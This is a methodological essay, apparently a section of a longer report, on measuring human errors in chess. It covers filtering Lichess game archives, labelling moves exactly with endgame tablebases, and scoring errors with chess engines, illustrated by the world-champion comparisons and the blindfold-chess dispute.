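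For club players the same cut may be too severe, since many of them have left the openings they know by move five. A researcher can instead drop a decision only if the position appears in that account's earlier games, though this requires searching those games and still misses lines the player studied at home. Filtering by opening name is riskier because Lichess has changed its opening names and codes over the years. *UniMaia* (2026) describes realigning the old ones with rules, approximate matching and manual checks.

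The remaining steps are to attach the player's rating for that speed of game and give every decision a player and game identifier. Park first converted account names to a single letter case so that one account could not appear as two. Storing ratings, clock times and endings alongside the moves also saves time. Badanin needed 22 hours to read and replay the archive, but under five hours to reapply the rating and clock filters to the stored version.

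### What one month provides

A single month of games can supply far more decisions than most studies need. The archive contains 86,483,328 standard games from June 2026. If 6% of them carry evaluations, as in the archive as a whole, that makes about 5.2 million games. At 66.5 half-moves per game, the average in Badanin's filtered games, they contain about 345 million half-moves. If 13% of those are from rapid games, that leaves about 45 million, or about 31 million after dropping the first 20 half-moves of each game.

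The 6% of games with evaluations are not a random sample, because usually someone, often one of the players, asked the site to analyse them. People may do that after a painful loss, which would make errors more common in these games than in games overall. The bias could also run the other way, because people who study their games may be more careful players. The net direction is hard to guess and could differ between beginners and experts.

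A researcher can compare error rates in evaluated and unevaluated games by drawing 10,000 unevaluated games at random, matching them with evaluated games by speed and rating, and running the same engine on both sets. At one second per position, the unevaluated games would take about 185 hours of computing, which is easy to spread over many processors. If the error rates differ, it is safer to use the random sample for the main analysis.

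### Engines, cheats and extra accounts

Players who secretly consult an engine make people look more accurate than they are. Suppose a share *c* of decisions comes from bots or cheats who err at rate *a*, and everyone else errs at rate *e*. The measured error rate is

(1 − *c*)*e* + *ca*.

If honest players err 5% of the time and the others never do, 2% contamination lowers the measured error rate only to 4.9%, but 76% contamination lowers it to 1.2%.

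Carlson looked up every account in the data through Lichess's programming interface and excluded 2,892 that were bots or that the site had flagged for breaking its terms. These accounts had supplied between 12% and 42% of the decisions at ratings of 2800 to 2900, and between 76% and 98% above 3000, but almost none between 1000 and 2500. Without this exclusion, computer play would make a graph of error against rating drop sharply at the top.

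The lookup finds only players whom the site has caught. *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (Keren, 2026) reports that Chess.com closes about 100,000 accounts a month for fair-play violations. In 2025, Lichess received 185,997 reports of cheating, and its moderators took 191,508 fair-play actions, some of them for rating manipulation. Undetected cheats also lower the error rate, probably most in difficult positions, where help is most useful. Removing every account with suspiciously few errors would overcorrect, because some of those players are simply good. Researchers can wait a few months before looking up accounts, to give moderators time to act, and can also check whether the finding appears in broadcast tournament games, where cheating is harder.

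One person may also hold several accounts. If each account is counted as a separate person, margins of error are too small, and a test on new players may include people already in the data. A strong player's new account can be underrated at first, which lowers the error rate measured for weaker players and makes skill seem to matter less. Sandbagging (losing on purpose to lower one's rating) is harder to deal with, because it adds deliberate mistakes during the losses and unusually good play afterwards. Lichess received 89,056 reports of sandbagging or its opposite, boosting, in 2025.

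The public files do not show how uncertain a rating is. As a rough substitute, Park dropped games in which either account had played fewer than ten games that month. The main statistic, which measures how well results in one group of accounts predict those in another, fell only from 0.69 to 0.65. This filter addresses unsettled ratings but can't show which accounts belong to the same person. The FIDE numbers in broadcast games can identify people, so those games are useful for checking any result that assumes the players are different people.

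### Ratings with different meanings

A rating of 1800 on one site does not mean the same skill as 1800 on another, because the players and rating formulas differ. If a researcher merges two sites, each rating band will mix people of unequal skill, which usually makes error rates appear to depend less on rating than they do. If one site also has faster games, merging can make that dependence look either weaker or stronger than it is. The simplest fix is to analyse each site and speed separately and then compare the patterns.

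The standard Elo formula can be inaccurate even within one site. It implies that a 100-point advantage raises a player's expected score from 0.50 to 0.64. On Lichess, Park found a rise of only about 0.10 among closely matched players, and had to estimate the relationship between rating difference and expected score from the games. Lichess also adjusted its rating system in 2025 to account for the advantage of moving first, so a study that spans the change should estimate this relationship separately before and after it.

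Some databases leave out weaker players altogether. FIDE originally listed only players rated above 2200. It lowered the threshold to 2000 in the 1990s and further after that. The standard deviation of ratings in Vaci and Bilalić's FIDE data is 178 points, compared with 358 in the German data. A narrower range weakens correlations. If *r* is the correlation between rating and some other measure in the full population, and *u* is the restricted standard deviation divided by the full one, the correlation in the restricted data is

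*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²),

provided the relationship is linear with even scatter. Here *u* is about 0.5, so a correlation of 0.50 would appear as 0.28.

When rating is the predictor, as in a study of how error changes with skill, this restriction shrinks the correlation but can leave the slope unchanged. When rating is the outcome, the slope changes too. Vaci, Gula and Bilalić (2014), in *Restricting range restricts conclusions*, plotted rating against age in both databases. FIDE players first appeared at around age ten with ratings near 1900 and improved much more slowly than German players, who entered as novices. The FIDE players also declined faster in old age.

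The same restriction affects conclusions about men and women. Studies of FIDE data regularly find differences in how the two groups acquire skill. Researchers using national databases also found differences in ratings, but could explain them by how many women take part and how many drop out. FIDE's records omit players who quit before reaching the threshold, so a national database, where one exists, is the better source for such questions. Filters can create the same problem in an unrestricted archive. Badanin kept only games in which both players were rated at least 1800, which would rule out a study of beginners' mistakes.

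### Prolific players

The FICS Games Database (2026) lists one account with 343,079 games since 1999, across all chess variants. At the server's 2013 average of 34 moves a game, that is more than 11 million decisions, presumably by one person. Small groups can also dominate a rating band. In Carlson's data, ten players made 39.1% of the decisions above a rating of 3000.

If frequent players err less than others, the average error rate will be too low for the typical player, and if they err more it will be too high. Either way, treating every move as independent will make the margin of error too small, for the reason given for laboratory samples. The weighting made a difference in Carlson's results. At ratings of 2900 to 3000, the new model predicted moves 11.9% better than its predecessor when every decision counted equally, but only 7.0% better for the typical player.

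Carlson capped each player at 1,500 decisions in the main set of players rated above 2500. After the cap, no three players together contributed more than 0.7% of the decisions in any rating band between 2500 and 2800. A researcher can calculate the margin of error by drawing players at random with replacement, keeping all of each player's decisions together, and repeating the analysis on a few hundred such draws. Decisions from the same game also belong together, because an early mistake can leave a player with a harder position for the next twenty moves.

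Park tested whether a finding depends on particular players by randomly assigning accounts to two groups and keeping only games between players in the same group. Two players land in the same group half the time, so this discards about half the data, but the archive is large enough that the remaining games are sufficient.

### Faults in the files

Lichess lists the known errors in its files. Evaluations may be wrong in many games from early December 2016, and in the openings of many games from July and the first half of August 2020. Some games from 12 March 2021 have incorrect results after a fire at a data centre. Before March 2016, and again in June 2020, some people played rated games against themselves.

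Even a small share of wrong evaluations can distort measured error rates, because players' errors are rare. Suppose a fault reverses 1% of the labels at random. A true error rate of 2% is then measured as about 3%, and a rate of 4% as about 4.9%, so a group that errs twice as often seems to err only two-thirds more. Researchers can leave out the affected dates or rerun the engine, and can drop any game with the same account on both sides. Lichess also lists seven games with illegal castling moves from before September 2016. They are too few to affect any result, but they can stop a program that replays games and accepts only legal moves.

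## Labelling errors exactly with endgame tablebases

Once researchers have a file of decision instances, they must judge whether each move was an error. A tablebase lets them do this exactly for every position it covers. *Play Chess with God* (Cox, 2008) explains that a few pieces can stand in relatively few positions, even though they can move in very many sequences. For example, a king and queen against a lone king have fewer than 40,000 essentially different arrangements. Ken Thompson, a computer scientist who began solving endings in the late 1970s, therefore wrote programs that searched positions instead of move sequences.

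### Working backward from checkmate

The method is called retrograde analysis. Chess Programming Wiki's *Retrograde Analysis* describes the version Thompson published in 1986. To find the positions that White wins, the program takes these steps:

1. List every position in which Black is to move and is already checkmated. Call this set *B*₀.
2. From each position in *B*₀, take back one White move in every possible way. White wins from each resulting position by playing that move again. The ones not already listed as wins form the set *W*₁.
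3. From each position in *W*₁, take back one Black move. The results are only candidates for lost positions, because Black may have another move that escapes.
4. Try all of Black's legal moves in each candidate. If every one leads to a position that White is known to win, add the candidate to *B*₁.
5. Go back to step 2 with *B*₁ in place of *B*₀, and continue until a round finds nothing new.

A position is won for White if White is to move and has at least one winning move, or if Black is to move and every move loses. These two conditions correspond to the maximum and minimum in the definition of minimax value. The program then swaps the colours to find Black's wins, and any legal position still unmarked is a draw. Stalemates, in which the player to move has no legal move but is not in check, stay unmarked because the program reaches positions only by taking moves back, and no move leads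 out of a stalemate.

Some moves lead to a different table. A capture leaves one piece fewer, so the program looks up the result in a smaller table that it finished earlier. A pawn that reaches the far end of the board promotes, becoming a queen, rook, bishop or knight, which leaves the same number of pieces but one pawn fewer. Programs therefore solve the endings without pawns first, then those with one pawn, then two, and so on.

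Players nearly always promote to a queen, but an exact table has to allow for the other pieces too. Lichess gives the example of a rook and three pawns against a rook and one pawn, where the possible promotions lead to 175 different eight-piece endings. Considering only queens would cut this to eight, but the table's results would then be wrong for some positions.

A programming mistake could also put wrong results in a table. Huntington and Haworth (2015), in *Depth to Mate and the 50-Move Rule*, warn that the results "are not self-evidently correct". The best check is for two people to solve the same ending with separate programs. Ronald de Man, posting as syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, solved four knights against two rooks in 2026, and his counts of wins, draws and losses matched those that another specialist, Marc Bourzutschky, had obtained with a separate program. Someone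 who only uses the tables should at least confirm that the downloaded files match their published checksums.

### One position, three moves

Let *v*(*P*) be the minimax value of position *P*, and let *P_m* be the position after move *m*. A White move is a blunder if *v*(*P_m*) < *v*(*P*), and a Black move is a blunder if *v*(*P_m*) > *v*(*P*), because Black minimizes the value. To label a move, a researcher looks up both positions in the tablebase.

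Suppose White has a king on e5 and a pawn on e6, Black has only a king on e7, and it is Black's move. The letter gives the column and the number gives the row, so the pawn promotes on e8. Black has three legal moves, because White's king and pawn guard the other squares around the black king and the white king protects the pawn from capture. In the table, K stands for a king move, a square alone for a pawn move, and + for check.

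| Black's first move | How play can continue | Result with best play | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ke8 | 2. Kd6 Kd8 3. e7+ Ke8 4. Ke6, stalemate | Draw | Not a blunder |
| Kd8 | 2. Kd6 Ke8 3. e7 Kf7 4. Kd7, and the pawn promotes | White wins | Blunder |
| Kf8 | 2. Kf6 Ke8 3. e7 Kd7 4. Kf7, and the pawn promotes | White wins | Blunder |

In the first line, White can avoid stalemate on move 4 only by leaving the pawn unprotected, and Black then takes it. If White tries 2. Kf6 instead, Black answers Kf8 and the same thing happens on the other side. If White retreats, the black king returns to e7.

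The second line shows how retrograde analysis finds the loss. After 3. e7, Black's only legal move is Kf7, which loses, so the position is lost for Black. One step earlier, White can reach that position by pushing the pawn, so the earlier position is won for White. Black's only alternative to 2...Ke8 was 2...Kc8, which also lets the pawn through, so the position after 2. Kd6 is lost for Black too.

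The value of the starting position is the minimum of 0, +1 and +1, so it is a draw (0). Two of the three legal moves are blunders. Anderson and colleagues call this fraction the blunder potential and use it to measure how dangerous a position is.

If it were White's move in the same position, the game would still be a draw, but White could not blunder. Black has only a king and can never win, so all five of White's legal moves keep the draw. Anderson and colleagues leave out such positions, and positions that are already lost, when they calculate blunder rates.

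Counting decisions in lost positions as correct would distort comparisons between players. Suppose two players each blunder in 10% of the positions where a blunder is possible. Half of the first player's positions are already lost, compared with a tenth of the second player's. If a researcher counted every decision, the first player would appear to blunder 5% of the time and the second 9%, only because the first player was in lost positions more often.

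Because of this exclusion, the label doesn't measure how well someone defends a lost position. Many tables also give the distance to a win, so a researcher could check whether the defender delayed the loss as long as possible. The result depends on how the table measures distance, since some count the moves to checkmate and others only the moves to the next winning capture or promotion. The longest defence against perfect play is not necessarily the hardest for a person to beat.

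### Which endings the tables cover

When Anderson and colleagues ran their study, the only seven-piece tablebases were proprietary and took up more than 100 terabytes. A complete seven-piece set has been free since 2018. It covers about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ positions in 18.4 terabytes, or roughly 0.35 bits per position by Lichess's calculation. Anyone repeating the study today could add the seven-piece endings for little more than the price of the disks.

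There are about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ legal eight-piece positions, nearly a hundred times as many as there are with seven pieces. Lichess hosts a partial eight-piece tablebase, called op1, which takes up 63 TiB (about 69 terabytes). It covers only 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions, but about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach in practice.

Every op1 position contains at least one opposing pair, a white pawn and a black pawn on the same file that block each other's path to promotion. The pawns don't have to be adjacent, so a white pawn on a2 and a black pawn on a7 count. A white pawn on a3 and a black pawn on a2 don't, because they have already passed each other. An opposing pair can be placed in 15 ways on each of the eight files, or 120 in total, compared with 48 × 47 = 2,256 ways to place one white and one black pawn without this condition.

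This condition reduces the number of positions and removes most of the other tables a program would need. Neither pawn in an opposing pair can promote until there is a capture, and any capture leads to a seven-piece position that is already solved. The program can therefore start with endings in which the opposing pair are the only pawns, then add a third pawn. If that pawn promotes without capturing anything, the opposing pair is still on the board, and the new position is in a table from the previous step. The same reasoning works for the fourth, fifth and sixth pawns.

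Op1 covers so many real endings because a game starts with eight opposing pairs of pawns, and at least one pair often survives until eight pieces are left. However, the covered endings differ from the rest because they all contain such a pair. To test whether an extra piece makes endings harder, a researcher should compare op1 positions with seven-piece positions that also contain an opposing pair, so that the effect of the extra piece isn't mixed with the effect of the pawns.

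The new tables can resolve positions that human analysts could not. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, Black had only one drawing move, a bishop move into the corner. According to Lichess, it took about thirty years to establish this convincingly, and a lookup in the op1 tables now confirms it.

De Man doesn't expect a complete eight-piece set before the end of 2030. His program can generate the tables on fairly ordinary hardware, and he estimates that the largest ones without pawns would take about two weeks each. But the full set has 2,520 tables and would fill between 1.5 and 2 petabytes, and he considers finding someone to host it the main problem. Some nine-piece positions with two opposing pawn pairs are easier, and Bourzutschky and Niklas Fiekas, who built the op1 service, have already solved those with no other pawns.

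### What an exact label leaves out

A player who blunders from a win to a draw gives up half a point, and one who blunders from a win to a loss gives up a whole point. Anderson and colleagues count these errors the same. Researchers can easily distinguish them by recording the size of the drop, since the tables give the position's value before and after the move. Errors in won and drawn positions are also worth reporting separately, because a player who is good at holding difficult draws may not be equally good at finishing won positions.

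A harder problem is that moves with the same value can differ greatly in how difficult they are for the opponent to answer. After Black's correct Ke8 in the example, all eight of White's legal moves keep the draw, so none is a blunder. If White plays Kd6, Black has two legal moves, and one of them loses. If White pushes the pawn to e7 instead, all three of Black's replies draw. A player hoping to win should prefer Kd6, but both moves get the same tablebase label.

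Choosing moves for the trouble they cause is sometimes called speculative play. Anderson and colleagues suggest that a softer definition of error could take it into account. If one drawing move leads opponents to lose much more often than another, choosing the less demanding move could count as a mistake. A natural measure is the expected score after each move,

*S*(*m*) = Pr(win) + ½ Pr(draw),

where the probabilities describe what happens between people. The size of the error is then the highest available *S* minus the *S* of the move played.

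This measure could also fail to count some real blunders as errors. A player who needs a win may choose a move that loses against perfect play, if the refutation is hard enough to find. The tablebase correctly records that the move worsened the position's value, but the gamble may have been sensible.

However, *S* has to be estimated from games or from a model trained on them, and it depends on the opponent. A move that troubles a beginner may not trouble a master. Using *S* alone would give up the main advantage of a tablebase, which is that its labels don't depend on who is playing. It seems better to keep the exact label and add a second measure. The simplest is the share of the opponent's replies that would be blunders, which can be computed directly from the tablebase. For the two White moves above, these shares are one half and zero. Anderson and colleagues use similar counts to help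 predict blunders, though not to define them.

The 50-move rule complicates the labelling. A player can claim a draw if both sides have made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and some wins take longer than that. python-chess' *Syzygy endgame tablebase probing*, the manual for a free programming library that reads the tables, therefore lists two results besides wins, draws and losses. These are "cursed wins", which the rule turns into draws, and "blessed losses", which are the same positions from the other side. For games played under the rule, a researcher should count both as draws. Otherwise, going from a cursed win to an ordinary draw would count as a blunder even though the player has lost nothing.

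The rule's effect varies by ending. Huntington and Haworth found that with two bishops against a knight, it turns 21% of the winning positions with White to move into draws, and 48% with Black to move. With a rook and pawn against a rook, a much more familiar ending, it changes none. No ending with fewer than five pieces is affected. These figures are for positions in the tables rather than positions from games, and they assume the last move was a capture or a pawn move. Anderson and colleagues judged the effect on their study negligible.

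The starting assumption matters when a player is winning but makes no progress. Let *c* be the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move, and let *n* be the number that the table gives until the next one that keeps the win. The player can still win only if

*n* + *c* ≤ 100.

With best play, *n* falls as *c* rises, so the sum stays the same. Suppose that *n* is 30 and *c* is 60, and the player shuffles a king without getting any closer. Each wasted move and its reply add two to the sum. After the sixth, the sum is 102 and the win is gone, although the table still lists every position as a win. A researcher can catch this by replaying the game to find *c* and marking the move that takes the sum past 100. The stored value of *n* can be off by one, so positions at the limit need a separate check. The op1 tables don't measure distance in this way, but Lichess shows where the rule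 makes a result uncertain, and a study can exclude those positions.

The label also applies only to moves. Tigran Petrosian and Viktor Korchnoi drew a game in 1976 from a position that was winning for White, according to the op1 tables. The label covers the error if White played a move that gave up the win, but not if the players agreed to a draw while White was still winning. It also misses resignations in drawn positions. A researcher can find these decisions by looking up the final position of every game that ended by agreement or resignation, but should count them separately because the player was not choosing among moves.

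The most serious limitation is that few decisions qualify. The 2016 study got fewer than one usable decision per tournament game, or about 1% of the moves in a typical master game. Seven-piece and op1 tables raise the share but still cover only the end of the game.

Not all games reach these endings, either. Strong players often resign lost positions and agree to draws in level ones, so the endings they play out tend to be those where the result is still in doubt. Beginners are more likely to continue until checkmate, which adds many easy decisions with a queen against a bare king. Pooling all these endings could make beginners look better than they are and reduce the apparent benefit of skill. Comparing players on the same position removes this problem. Players in fast games also often reach the ending with only seconds left, so it helps to compare players with similar amounts of time on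 the clock. Neither adjustment shows how often the same players make errors in the opening or middle game, where researchers have to rely on engine estimates.

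## Labelling errors with chess engines

To turn an engine's evaluations into a measure of error, researchers usually start by calculating the loss,

loss = *e*(best move) − *e*(move played),

where *e* is the engine's evaluation from the point of view of the player choosing. If the engine gives its own first choice +40 centipawns and the move played −25, the loss is 65. The researcher still has to decide how deeply the engine should search, how many moves it should evaluate, and how large a loss counts as an error.

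### Depth and number of moves

An engine searches a position one half-move deep, then two, then three, using each pass to decide which moves to examine first in the next. A researcher can stop it after a fixed time or at a fixed depth. Fixed depth is usually better because, as Guid and Bratko explain in *Computer Analysis of Chess Champions*, it gives complicated positions more computing time and produces the same evaluations on different computers, so a researcher can divide the work among them. The engine should run on a single processor thread, because parallel searches can vary from one run to the next.

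A search depth means little without the engine's name and version. In *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014) set Rybka to a depth of 13, Houdini and Komodo to 17, and Stockfish to 19 so that the four engines would be roughly equal in strength.

Deeper searches take longer. Acher and Esnault (2016) report in *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines* that a basic machine in 2015 needed about six seconds per position to run Stockfish to depth 20. Their 4.78 million games contained 380 million positions, which they cut to 270 million by removing repeated positions and known openings. One machine would still have needed about 50 years to analyse these, so they used more than 200 processor cores for two months.

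These timings are for an engine's normal mode, in which it fully evaluates only its first choice and drops other moves once they look worse. If the player chose a different move, the researcher runs the engine again on the position after that move. The second search starts half a move later, so at the same nominal depth it reaches half a move further into the game. The calculated loss can therefore be negative. Replacing negative losses with zero while keeping overestimated losses would raise the average.

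The alternative is to have the engine evaluate many moves in the same search. This makes their evaluations comparable and shows what else the player could have chosen, but it takes a lot of computation. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) used Rybka 3 to evaluate up to 50 moves per position to depth 13. This took one processor core six to eight hours per game, or roughly six minutes for each of the about 70 positions analysed in a typical game. A faster compromise is to search only the best move and the move played, both to the same depth. This gives a fair measure of the loss but no information about the other options.

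Random errors in the engine's evaluations inflate the average loss, because the engine's first choice is the move with the highest estimate, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose two moves are equally good, the engine's evaluation of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 centipawns, and the player picks one at random. The average loss is then 10/√π, or about 5.6 centipawns, although neither choice is a mistake. With five equally good moves, it is about 11.6. Average loss therefore exaggerates error most in positions with many good moves. A deeper search helps if it makes the evaluations less noisy.

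### Thresholds, averages and winning chances

The simplest way to label errors is to count every loss above some threshold. Guid and Bratko used 100 centipawns, and other researchers have used 150. A threshold is easy to explain and filters out most of the small random errors in evaluations. But a 150-centipawn threshold counts a loss of 151 centipawns as an error and a loss of 149 as none, and it does not flag a player who loses 60 centipawns on every move.

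Thresholds don't carry over from one engine to another. Regan and colleagues found that the Stockfish versions of the time gave values about 1.5 times as large as those from the other three engines. A move that lost 100 centipawns according to Rybka would have lost about 150 according to Stockfish. A researcher who switched from Rybka to Stockfish and kept a threshold of 150 would have counted more errors in the same games.

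Average loss needs no threshold and uses every decision. However, one loss of 500 centipawns in 40 moves gives the same average as 40 losses of 12.5, and the two patterns probably have different causes. The average also penalises sensible play in decided positions. A player who is a queen ahead may choose a safe move that the engine rates 200 centipawns below the best one, with no real risk to the win. Guid and Bratko therefore discarded moves when the evaluations of both the best move and the move played were outside the range from −2 to +2 pawns.

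Researchers can also convert evaluations into expected scores, so that an error counts according to how much it hurts the player's chances. Regan and colleagues fitted a curve to 10,317 tournament games. In its simplest form, the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−0.0076*x*)),

where *x* is Stockfish's evaluation in centipawns. Going from 0 to −100 lowers the expected score from 0.50 to 0.32, while going from +400 to +300 lowers it only from 0.95 to 0.91.

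The right curve depends on who is playing. Park notes that Lichess calibrated its conversion on players rated about 2300, while Stockfish's developers based theirs on games the engine played against itself. Neither reliably shows how often a beginner wins with an extra rook. It is better to fit the curve to games by the kind of player in the study.

A player's expected score also depends on whose turn it is. Regan and colleagues found that, at the same evaluation, people score two to three percentage points less when they are to move than when their opponent is. This is probably because the player to move has the first opportunity to make a serious mistake. The gap does not appear in games between computers. A researcher should therefore compare the expected scores after the best move and after the move played, since the opponent is to move in both. Comparing expected scores before and after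 a move would make any sound move appear to gain two or three points.

### Judging the world champions

In 2006 Guid and Bratko compared world champions who never met by running the chess engine Crafty on 1,397 games from championship matches. The games involved fourteen champions, from Wilhelm Steinitz in 1886 to Vladimir Kramnik. The analysis began at move 12, partly because recent champions had benefited from a century of opening study, and Crafty searched 12 half-moves deep, or 13 in the endgame. Analysing more than 37,000 positions took 36 machines over ten days, or about 14 minutes of machine time per position.

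José Raúl Capablanca, champion from 1921 to 1927, had the lowest average loss, at 0.101 pawns per move. Kramnik was close behind with 0.106, and Steinitz came last with 0.230. Capablanca lost more than a pawn on 1.1% of his moves and Steinitz on 5.4%.

Capablanca also faced the simplest positions. To measure complexity, Guid and Bratko followed Crafty's first choice as the search deepened from two half-moves to twelve. Whenever it changed, they added the evaluation gap between the best and second-best moves at the new depth, so a switch between two equal moves added nothing. When they recalculated each champion's average for the same mix of complexity, Kramnik came first with 0.105 and Capablanca second with 0.111.

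Players erred more in complex positions, which Guid and Bratko took as support for their complexity measure. But the chess engine Crafty supplied both the complexity scores and the estimates of how much each move lost. If Crafty's first choice keeps changing as it searches deeper, its evaluation of the player's move is probably less reliable too, so some of the extra measured error may come from Crafty rather than the players.

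Readers raised the more basic objection that Crafty's rating, about 2620, was lower than that of many of the champions it was used to judge. In response, Guid and Bratko repeated the analysis with stronger programs in *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*. Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3 all ranked Capablanca above Max Euwe and Euwe above Steinitz at every depth tested. Crafty gave the same order even when it searched only two half-moves deep. Champions with similar scores were harder to separate. Crafty ranked Anatoly Karpov above Garry Kasparov, while Rybka 3 reversed them and rated Bobby Fischer much more highly than Crafty had.

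A weak engine can rank players correctly, but its evaluation of a single position is much less reliable. Guid and Bratko give a position from a 1914 game between Emanuel Lasker and Capablanca that ten program versions evaluated at depth 12. The results ranged from +0.20 to −0.35 pawns, and two successive versions of Deep Shredder differed by 0.35. The average losses also varied between programs, so a loss of 0.10 measured with Crafty can't be compared with 0.10 measured with Rybka.

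### Using all the options

Average loss compares only the move played with the best move in each position, so a player who finds the best move gets a loss of zero whether the second-best was almost as good or would have lost a rook. Regan and Haworth instead used the values of all the reasonable moves to estimate how likely a player of a given strength is to choose each one.

They first adjusted the losses to give less weight to differences in lopsided positions, because they found in more than 150,000 games that average loss rises steadily as either side gets further ahead, and that it is higher for the side that is behind. At an evaluation of *x* pawns, a small change counts for only 1/(1 + |*x*|) of its size. Adding up these small changes from 0 to a positive *x* gives ln(1 + *x*). The table shows the adjusted value of a one-pawn loss next to the fall in expected score from the curve above.

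| Change in evaluation | Scaled loss | Fall in expected score |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to −1 | ln 2 = 0.69 | 0.18 |
| From +3 to +2 | ln 4 − ln 3 = 0.29 | 0.09 |
| From −3 to −4 | ln 5 − ln 4 = 0.22 | 0.05 |

Regan and colleagues later found the same rise in average loss with four engines and considered two explanations. Players may judge differences in proportion to the total, much as a shopper cares less about saving $10 on a car than on a book. Or they may sensibly take more risks when a small loss barely affects the expected score. Under the second explanation, players facing someone 150 rating points stronger or weaker should be most careful at an evaluation other than zero, because a gap that large offsets about a pawn. But players made the smallest errors near zero whoever they faced. This favours the first explanation, although Regan and colleagues call it only a partial test.

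The scaling is unsuitable for some studies, such as those testing whether people play worse when they are losing. Regan and Haworth chose the scale to even out that difference, so scaled losses will hide much of it.

The model describes a player, or a group of similar players, with two numbers. Sensitivity, *s*, reflects how well they distinguish between moves of similar value, and a smaller *s* means finer judgement. Consistency, *c*, reflects how reliably they avoid moves that are clearly worse. If *d_i* is the scaled loss of move *i*, the model first calculates

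*y_i* = exp(−(*d_i*/*s*)^*c*),

which is 1 for the best move and closer to 0 for worse ones. The probability of choosing move *i* is then

*p_i* = *p*₀^(1/*y_i*),

where *p*₀ is the probability of choosing the best move. The probabilities must add up to 1, which determines *p*₀.

Suppose a position has three moves with scaled losses of 0, 0.1 and 0.5 pawns, and the player has *s* = 0.09 and *c* = 0.5, values typical of someone rated between 2500 and 2600.

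| Scaled loss | *y* | 1/*y* | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 0.349 | 2.87 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 0.095 | 10.56 | 1% |

A computer finds *p*₀ by trying values until *p*₀ + *p*₀^2.87 + *p*₀^10.56 equals 1, which happens at about 0.669. Dividing each *y* by the sum of all the *y* values would be simpler, but it gives the worst move a probability of almost 7%. Regan and Haworth found that the version with powers fitted real games better.

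For a player rated 1600, with *s* = 0.168 and *c* = 0.436, the probabilities are about 60%, 32% and 8%. This player finds the best move nearly as often as the stronger player but chooses the worst one more than five times as often.

Regan and Haworth estimated *s* and *c* from tournament games between players with nearly the same rating, using 5,000 to 25,000 decisions per rating group. They left out the first eight moves, repeated positions, and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead. They then looked for the values whose predictions best matched the moves people chose. The table gives some of their results for 2006 to 2009, with *c* smoothed to follow a straight line.

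| Rating | *s* | *c* | Chose the engine's first move | Average scaled loss (pawns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.080 | 0.513 | 56.3% | 0.056 |
| 2500 | 0.093 | 0.499 | 53.1% | 0.071 |
| 2300 | 0.111 | 0.485 | 50.3% | 0.088 |
| 2100 | 0.130 | 0.471 | 47.7% | 0.102 |
| 1900 | 0.153 | 0.457 | 45.0% | 0.125 |
| 1800 | 0.149 | 0.450 | 45.4% | 0.122 |
| 1600 | 0.168 | 0.436 | 42.9% | 0.137 |

Apart from a small reversal between 1800 and 1900, play improves steadily with rating. The strongest group agrees with the engine only 13 percentage points more often than the weakest, but its average loss is less than half the weakest group's. Agreement with the engine is therefore a poor measure of error on its own, because it counts a harmless second choice the same as a serious blunder.

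The fitted values also changed little over three decades. For players rated 2500, *s* was 0.091 in the late 1970s, 0.092 in the early 1990s and 0.093 in the late 2000s. Regan and Haworth concluded that there had been little or no rating inflation, meaning a given rating still indicated about the same quality of play.

The model is most useful in studies of error as a baseline. In the three-move example, the expected scaled loss is 0.039 pawns for the stronger player and 0.071 for the weaker one. A researcher can add up the expected losses over the positions a player faced and compare the total with the player's actual loss. A player like Capablanca then gets less credit for avoiding errors in positions that offered few chances to make them.

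The model treats each decision as independent, although players often follow a plan for several moves. It also uses only the list of values, so a routine recapture and a hidden sacrifice get the same probability if the alternatives have the same losses. *Time and Difficulty* (Regan, 2024) describes a later version that corrects part of this with a third parameter, *h*, based on how each move looked at shallower depths. This lets the model allow for moves that seem good until someone looks further ahead.

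### The blindfold dispute

A long argument about blindfold chess shows how much the engine and the choice of games can affect error counts. At a yearly tournament in Monaco, leading grandmasters played each opponent once in an ordinary rapid game and once blindfold, looking at an empty board on a screen. Chabris and Hearst (2003) used an engine to count moves that lost at least 1.5 pawns in the 1993–1998 tournaments. They found 6.85 per 1,000 moves in rapid games and 7.63 in blindfold games, a difference that was not statistically significant. The abstract, reproduced in *Selected Publications* (Chabris, 2016), calls this surprising, given the extra burden on memory.

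Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic (2010), in *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game*, analysed the same tournaments with Rybka 3 and added those from 2002 to 2007. They kept the 1.5-pawn threshold but ignored errors that left the same player at least three pawns ahead.

| Tournaments | Analysis | Errors per 1,000 moves, rapid | Errors per 1,000 moves, blindfold |
|---|---|---|---|
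| 1993–1998 | Chabris and Hearst | 6.85 | 7.63 |
| 1993–1998 | Jeremic and colleagues | 7.21 | 9.02 |
| 2002–2007 | Jeremic and colleagues | 5.84 | 8.42 |

In the older tournaments, the new analysis more than doubled the gap, from 0.78 to 1.81 errors per 1,000 moves. Jeremic and colleagues found that the gap was significant when they counted errors per move (*p* = 0.035) but not per game (*p* = 0.108). Blindfold games were about three moves shorter, which gave blindfold players fewer chances to err in each game. The count per move is therefore the better comparison, so even the older games provide some evidence that playing blindfold increases errors.

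In the newer tournaments, the difference was significant on both counts. Jeremic and colleagues argued that grandmasters had become better at rapid chess because ordinary tournaments had also sped up. But the evidence that the gap had changed is weak. One result can be significant and another not without the two differing significantly from each other. Here the gap grew by about 0.8 errors per 1,000 moves, and the uncertainties they report imply a standard error of roughly 1.0 for that change.

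The players in the newer tournaments also had higher ratings, averaging 2730 in 2007 compared with 2634 in 1993. Jeremic and colleagues attributed this to rating inflation. If Regan and Haworth are right that there was little inflation, the later players were stronger, and that alone could explain why they made fewer errors in rapid games.

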